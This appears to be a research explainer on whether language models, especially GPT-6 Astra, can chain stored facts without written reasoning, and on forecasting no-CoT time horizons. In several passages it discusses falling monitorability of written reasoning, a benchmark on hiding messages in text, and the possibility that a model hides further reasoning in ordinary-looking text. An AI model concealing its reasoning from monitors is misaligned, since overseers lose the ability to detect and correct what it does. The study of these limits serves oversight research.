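Astra does much better when the prompt contains the facts. It answered all 1,000 questions correctly in a lookup test with chains of up to ten hops, while the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 63%. But a transformer can follow ten links in a prompt with as few as five layers by using the pointer-doubling method, so this result doesn't show that Astra can make ten lookups in a row from memory.

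### How much can 24 questions show?

The test shows clearly that Astra is better than Sol at these questions, but it has too few different questions to give a reliable success rate for chains of a given length. There are only 24, and four of them are versions of the same one. Repeating a prompt 20 or 50 times only measures how consistently a model answers that prompt.

Even for a single prompt, the uncertainty can be large. Astra's 20% on the longest airport question comes from four correct answers out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 44%. Repeated answers can also overstate a model's ability, because a model that makes a lucky guess may make the same guess every time.

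Subramani wrote the questions by hand and calls the study less systematic than work on time horizons. Subramani didn't test each fact separately, so some of Sol's failures could come from missing knowledge. That seems unlikely for Belgrade's airport or the atomic numbers of light elements, but possible for rarer facts. The charts include all 24 prompts, and Astra did at least as well as Sol on every one, so the gap doesn't come from choosing only favourable examples. Both scored zero on one prompt, which asks the model to decode a scrambled message.

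### What OpenAI has said about Astra's depth

The claim that Astra loops its layers comes from a report in The Information published shortly before the model's release. According to the same report, OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the model's written reasoning legible (*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*).

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded on social media that the depth of Astra's computation graph is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Fortune (2026) reports that he also promised more details of the architecture. His statement doesn't establish whether Astra reuses its layers. As Raschka points out, it would also fit a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4. It doesn't compare Astra with Sol, so we don't know how much depth changed between the two models Subramani tested.

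Two official OpenAI pages, the *Safety overview* for Astra (2026) and Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), don't discuss looping, recurrent depth or serial depth. Pachocki does say that improved pretraining has made models much smarter without written reasoning.

### Is looping the reason for Astra's improvement?

Subramani suspects that models that reuse their layers, called looped models, do manage longer chains. A looped model gets several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. It also carries whole vectors from one loop to the next, and a vector can hold far more information than a single written token.

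Pachocki's figure is a weaker objection to this idea than it may seem. In Kohli and colleagues' eight-layer comparison, models of equal depth differed greatly in how well they combined facts. In the simple calculation above, two loops also beat twice as many separate layers. But these results come from tiny models and an idealised case, and nobody has published a matched comparison at Astra's scale.

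Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, instead attributed the decline in Astra's monitorability to more intelligent models, not to "architecture changes". Monitorability is how well people can detect what a model is doing from its written reasoning, so Korbak's remark wasn't specifically about chains of facts. Subramani objects that intelligence alone doesn't explain the result, because something inside the model must let it make more lookups in a row.

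Better training could provide such a mechanism without looping. If the training text more often requires a fact as a second or third step, the later layers can learn their own copies of it. Further training alone greatly improved Yu, Xing and colleagues' model on four-fact questions, though it helped much less on longer ones. OpenAI has far more data and computing power than they had.

Raschka thinks Astra very probably uses looping but that improved training methods and data matter more. One study he describes, *SMELT*, estimated that looping reduces the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy in predicting text by about 7% to 18%. The gain is modest, but average prediction accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model chains lookups, since most text doesn't require it. Saunshi and colleagues' looped models were better suited to reasoning despite being worse at predicting text.

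Contamination is the least likely explanation. Before running these tests, Subramani suspected that Astra had already seen the mathematics problems used to measure its no-CoT time horizon, which was unusually long. Subramani no longer strongly suspects this. Many of the new questions were ones Subramani made up, so their answers are unlikely to have been in the training data. Astra could also handle roughly three times as many steps as other OpenAI models in long sequences of randomly generated calculations. Hidden written reasoning is unlikely too, since a model that could write out its steps should rarely fail the airport question.

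People outside OpenAI still can't easily separate the effects of looping from those of better training, and both may have contributed. OpenAI could test this by training an ordinary model with the same data and effective depth as Astra and comparing the two on new chains of facts. If Astra does loop its layers, running it with fewer loops would take less compute, but a model trained to use several loops might do badly with fewer for reasons unrelated to combining facts.

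## Can the trends be extrapolated to future models?

The trends can be extrapolated only over short periods, and more safely for recall than for combining facts. A forecast made in June 2026 was that models would reach about 7 minutes of human-equivalent reasoning without written steps by 2028, but GPT-6 Astra probably passed that figure in September 2026. A 2023 forecast of progress was also too low.

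### Leo Gao's two questions

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao suggested that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. Gao turned this into two questions on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events:

- **Easier:** add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died.
- **Harder:** name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

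Greenblatt tried both questions on the leading models of late 2025:

| | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 128 of 128 correct | 0 of 128 correct |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 128 of 128 correct | About 80% with filler tokens, 20% without |

Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong and that both markets should resolve to yes.

The market's rules make the outcome less clear. The page for the easier question, *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought*, forbids including solved examples of similar questions in the prompt. Greenblatt's usual prompt for Gemini contained 20 solved examples, but Claude Opus 4.5 didn't need any for the easier question.

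Gao also said in the comments that the aim was to test a general skill, so a model should get close to 99% on simple sums like this one, and a score of 70% would mean something was wrong. On 300 similar sums, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 84.7% when the prompt repeated the question five times and contained no solved examples. If it knew these facts as well as those in Greenblatt's chains, it would have scored about 99% by combining them perfectly. So it passed on the sum Gao chose but did not meet Gao's standard for similar sums.

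Traders put the chance of a yes at 90% shortly before the easier market's closing date of 1 January 2026. In September 2026, Subramani noted that one of Gao's markets was still unresolved at 68%, perhaps because the result is hard to verify.

### Measuring reasoning in human time

Gao's questions have only two outcomes, so they can't show how fast models are improving, but a no-CoT time horizon can. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics problems and a doubling time of nine months. Claude Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, based on how long a typical entrant in the AIME, a selective US school competition, would need for each problem.

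Redwood Research and several partner groups extended this work in June 2026 in a study called *Think Fast*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks. These cover mathematics, coding, knowledge, the use of software tools and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in text. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper. The researchers had measured times for some benchmarks and used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7 for many others.
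2. Make the model answer without writing any reasoning first.
3. Fit a logistic (S-shaped) curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time.
4. Find the time at which the curve crosses 50%. That is the model's horizon.

The curve has this form:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* × log(*h* / *t*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the horizon, and *a* is the steepness of the curve. If *a* is 0.5, for example, a model with a horizon of 3 minutes should solve a third of 12-minute tasks.

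The researchers also measured difficulty in a second way, by the smallest number of reasoning tokens that OpenAI's o3-mini needed to solve each question:

| | Human time | o3-mini tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's horizon | 3 minutes | 1,500 |
| Doubling time (95% interval) | 373 days (167 to 691) | 437 days (341 to 571) |
| Forecast for 2028 | 7 minutes | 3,700 |
| Forecast for 2030 | 25 minutes | 12,000 |

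The central estimate changed little when the researchers dropped any single model, and doubling times for separate subjects ranged from 246 to 387 days. But the interval is too wide for a useful long-range forecast. Starting from 3 minutes in April 2026, the slow end of the interval (doubling every 691 days) would give about 12 minutes at the start of 2030, while the fast end (doubling every 167 days) would give about 13 hours. When the researchers used only questions with measured human times, the interval was even wider, from 166 to 1,883 days.

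### Few of the tests ask for stored facts

These horizons give little direct evidence about chains of stored facts. Redwood Research says the suite includes some factual recall, but many questions depend heavily on reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* lists 37 of the benchmarks. Judging by their names, about four mainly test knowledge of the world: two sets of A-level questions (British school-leaving exams), the science test GPQA Diamond and a set of crosswords. None seems to require chains of stored facts like Greenblatt's.

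Astra's gains over GPT-5.5 were smaller on these four than on the five tests that the post groups as abstract reasoning:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| A-level, multiple choice | 81% | 89% |
| A-level, text answers | 69% | 78% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder grid puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
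| Chains of lookups in the prompt | 63% | 100% |
| Sally-Anne (tracking what people believe) | 59% | 99% |

The average gain is 13 points on the first four and 50 on the other five. GPT-5.5 already did well on the A-level questions, which left less room to improve, but that can't explain the small gain on crosswords. Astra seems to have improved more at working with information than at storing it.

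A longer time horizon still doesn't show how many hops a model can follow. Astra often gets fact chains wrong that Subramani thinks people who know the facts could answer in less than two minutes, which is far below any of the main estimates of Astra's horizon. Chains of stored facts are unusually hard for a model to follow without writing, given how little time they take a person.

### How far off was the forecast?

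GPT-5.5's horizon was about 3 minutes in April 2026. At one doubling every 373 days, the best model in September 2026 should have reached about 4 minutes:

3 × 2^(135/373) ≈ 3.9

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's time horizon without written reasoning is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The probable range is roughly two to three doublings above the trend, which would not have reached it for another two to three years. Even the shortest doubling time in the trend's interval, 167 days, gives a horizon of only about 5 minutes.

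The comparison is cleaner in mathematics, because Astra still gets 23% of the competition problems wrong. Extrapolating Greenblatt's trend gives about 7 minutes by September 2026. The direct fit for Astra on these problems gives 15 minutes, and the median across resampled data is 24 minutes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone. These figures are one to two doublings above Greenblatt's trend, although the studies may not have estimated human times in the same way.

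The individual benchmark scores are much better evidence than the horizons that Astra is better than GPT-5.5. Astra did at least as well on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and its average score was 19.5 points higher. The horizons alone don't prove that it is better, because the 95% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 50 seconds to 62 minutes, which includes Astra's whole range. We can be confident that there was a large jump, but much less confident about its size in minutes.

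### Why Astra's horizon is so uncertain

Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5. Such benchmarks are saturated, meaning they are too easy to show where the model starts to fail. But Astra did badly on some puzzles that people solve quickly. It solved only 15% of KenKen puzzles, number grids similar to sudoku. Because Astra scored high on some long tasks and low on some short ones, the fitted curve is almost flat.

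A flat curve makes the crossing point very sensitive to small errors. For the 31 short-answer benchmarks, the steepness *a* is 0.276, and the curve crosses 50% at 2.5 hours. Suppose the true success rate at that length were 55% instead of 50%. The horizon would then be longer by a factor of:

exp(log(0.55 / 0.45) / 0.276) ≈ 2.1

An error of five points would therefore change the estimate by as much as a year of progress on the *Think Fast* trend.

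The researchers didn't believe the figure of 2.5 hours, so they added ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. This reduced the estimate to 19 minutes. The result depends on how many such benchmarks they add. These are the median estimates when the shortest one has two-hour tasks:

| Hypothetical benchmarks added | Horizon | 95% interval |
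|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| 1 | 1.1 hours | 9 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 39 minutes | 9 minutes to 4.9 hours |
| 10 | 21 minutes | 8 to 57 minutes |
| 20 | 16 minutes | 7 to 37 minutes |

One reader objected that nothing in the data supports the zeros. Based on the plotted scores, the reader wouldn't have been surprised if Astra solved 60% of tasks that take two to four hours. On this view, Astra has no well-defined horizon, and we can say only that it would probably be above 8 minutes.

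A researcher replied that the original curve isn't informative either when a model saturates so many tests. Astra already fails many short puzzles, so a fuller suite would presumably include long ones that it fails completely. The researcher conceded that the method was "not super principled".

A score of zero is reasonable for the longest tasks but doubtful for the shortest. The curve fitted to the real data predicts that Astra would solve 52% of two-hour tasks, which contradicts a zero there. But it also predicts 27% on 96-hour tasks, which is hard to believe for a model that can't write anything down. The lower limit of about 8 minutes is therefore more trustworthy than the upper limit of an hour, because it hardly changes with the number of added benchmarks.

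Without the saturated benchmarks, the estimated horizon is 9 minutes, which the researchers consider too low because the excluded tests are the ones on which Astra did best. Separate horizons for the 16 benchmarks with usable results range from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of another model's actions, with a median of about 4 minutes. The median happens to match the trend, but it isn't comparable with GPT-5.5's 3 minutes, which comes from a fit that includes easy benchmarks.

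### What the forecast took for granted

Extrapolating a trend assumes that whatever produced it will continue. A new architecture can break that assumption. Astra, for example, reportedly reuses its layers. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes tracking such changes by measuring serial depth, building on a definition from Google DeepMind. If developers published this number, forecasters would know when a new model might not follow the old trend. Serial depth wouldn't be enough by itself, because models of equal depth can differ greatly in how well they combine facts.

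The forecast also assumes that researchers test every model in the same way. They gave Astra a new system prompt that put it in "immediate-recall mode" and told it not to plan or check its answer. They also took one answer per question from Astra and eight from the other models, because Astra doesn't let users adjust the randomness of its answers. The researchers don't think these changes affected the analysis, but changing the prompt alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on sums of two facts by about 20 points, so part of Astra's lead could come from the prompt. Running GPT-5.5 again with Astra's prompt would show whether it does.

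Another assumption is that the time a task takes people measures its difficulty for a model. A reader of *Think Fast* noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 did well on tasks of less than a minute and on tasks of about an hour, but poorly on five-minute tasks. Few of the short-answer tests take people more than half an hour, and the ones that do mostly involve checking for sabotage. A person may need most of that time to read the material, while a transformer processes the whole text in parallel. A model can therefore have a long time horizon on such tasks without being able to carry out many dependent steps.

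Finally, extrapolating from a single exponential line means assuming a steady pace across model generations and companies, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than Claude Opus 4 on fact chains. The pace has also changed for models that can write out their reasoning. According to Redwood Research, horizons with and without written reasoning grew at similar rates until GPT-4, after which those with written reasoning grew about twice as fast. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that horizons on cybersecurity tasks were doubling every 4.7 months, about half the doubling time it had estimated three months earlier. The institute describes its fitted curve as neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

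### Can we extrapolate the number of hops?

Chain length could grow suddenly even if models improve gradually at joining facts. If every join succeeds equally often, with probability *q*, a model that knows all the facts answers a chain of *n* hops with probability *q*ⁿ⁻¹. Its success rate falls to 50% at:

*n* = 1 + log 0.5 / log *q*

| Success rate per join | Chain length at 50% success |
|---|---|
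| 31% (Claude Opus 4) | 1.6 hops |
| 60% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 2.4 hops |
| 80% | 4.1 hops |
| 90% | 7.6 hops |
| 95% | 14.5 hops |

Raising *q* from 60% to 80% adds fewer than two hops, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds seven. A straight line through the first two rows would badly underestimate the later ones.

Real models seem to hit another limit before they benefit fully from this. Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score predicted its three-hop score well but not its failure at four hops. Something similar happened to Astra on Subramani's airport question. Its scores of 70% at four hops and 62% at five both fit a success rate of 89% per join, which predicts 55% at six hops, but Astra scored 20%. This is only one question, and the same rate also underestimates Astra's perfect score at three hops. Still, in both cases, extrapolating from shorter chains would not have predicted the drop.

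The drop in accuracy on longer chains could come from too few layers, a rare fact, or an intermediate answer that the model has trouble using. Forecasting how long a chain future models can handle requires knowing the cause, because more training might remove one of these limits and leave another in place.

### Which projections are safer?

Recall of single facts is the safest quantity to project. It rises steadily with the logarithm of model size across dozens of models, and researchers can check the trend separately for common and rare facts. Projections are most reliable for average accuracy within one model family, at sizes not far beyond those already tested. Projected recall sets an upper limit on how often a model could answer by combining facts, but it doesn't predict how close the model will come to that limit.

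A controlled experiment could support short-range forecasts of how well larger models combine facts. Researchers would train several sizes of one architecture on the same mix of text, test them with the same prompt on new questions, and hold out the largest model to check the forecast. The questions would have to keep every model's score well above chance and well below 100%. No such test of natural fact chains seems to exist for models of frontier size.

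We can also be fairly confident that the best model a year from now will combine facts at least as well as today's best. An individual new release could still do worse, since a company may choose a smaller model or limit its use of an architecture that makes reasoning harder to monitor.

Predictions that models will remain unable to do something have a poor record. Besides Gao's, examples include the suggestion in early 2024 that weak second hops might reflect a fundamental limitation, and the original version of *The Two-Hop Curse* later that year. Forecasts can also be too optimistic. Greenblatt expected late-2025 models to correctly answer about half of the questions asking for the sum of five facts, but they answered fewer.

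Forecasts should allow for jumps in the horizon as well as steady growth. If Astra's horizon is 15 to 40 minutes and the old doubling time of about a year still applies, the best models will reach 30 to 80 minutes by September 2027. A second jump of two doublings would take them to between 2 and 5 hours. That range is too wide for a developer to plan around a date, so testing each new model before release is more useful than relying on the trend. Redwood Research recommends that AI companies track these horizons themselves, and says its tests are cheap to run. It describes the results as a lower bound, because a model might do better with a different prompt or hide further reasoning in ordinary-looking text.
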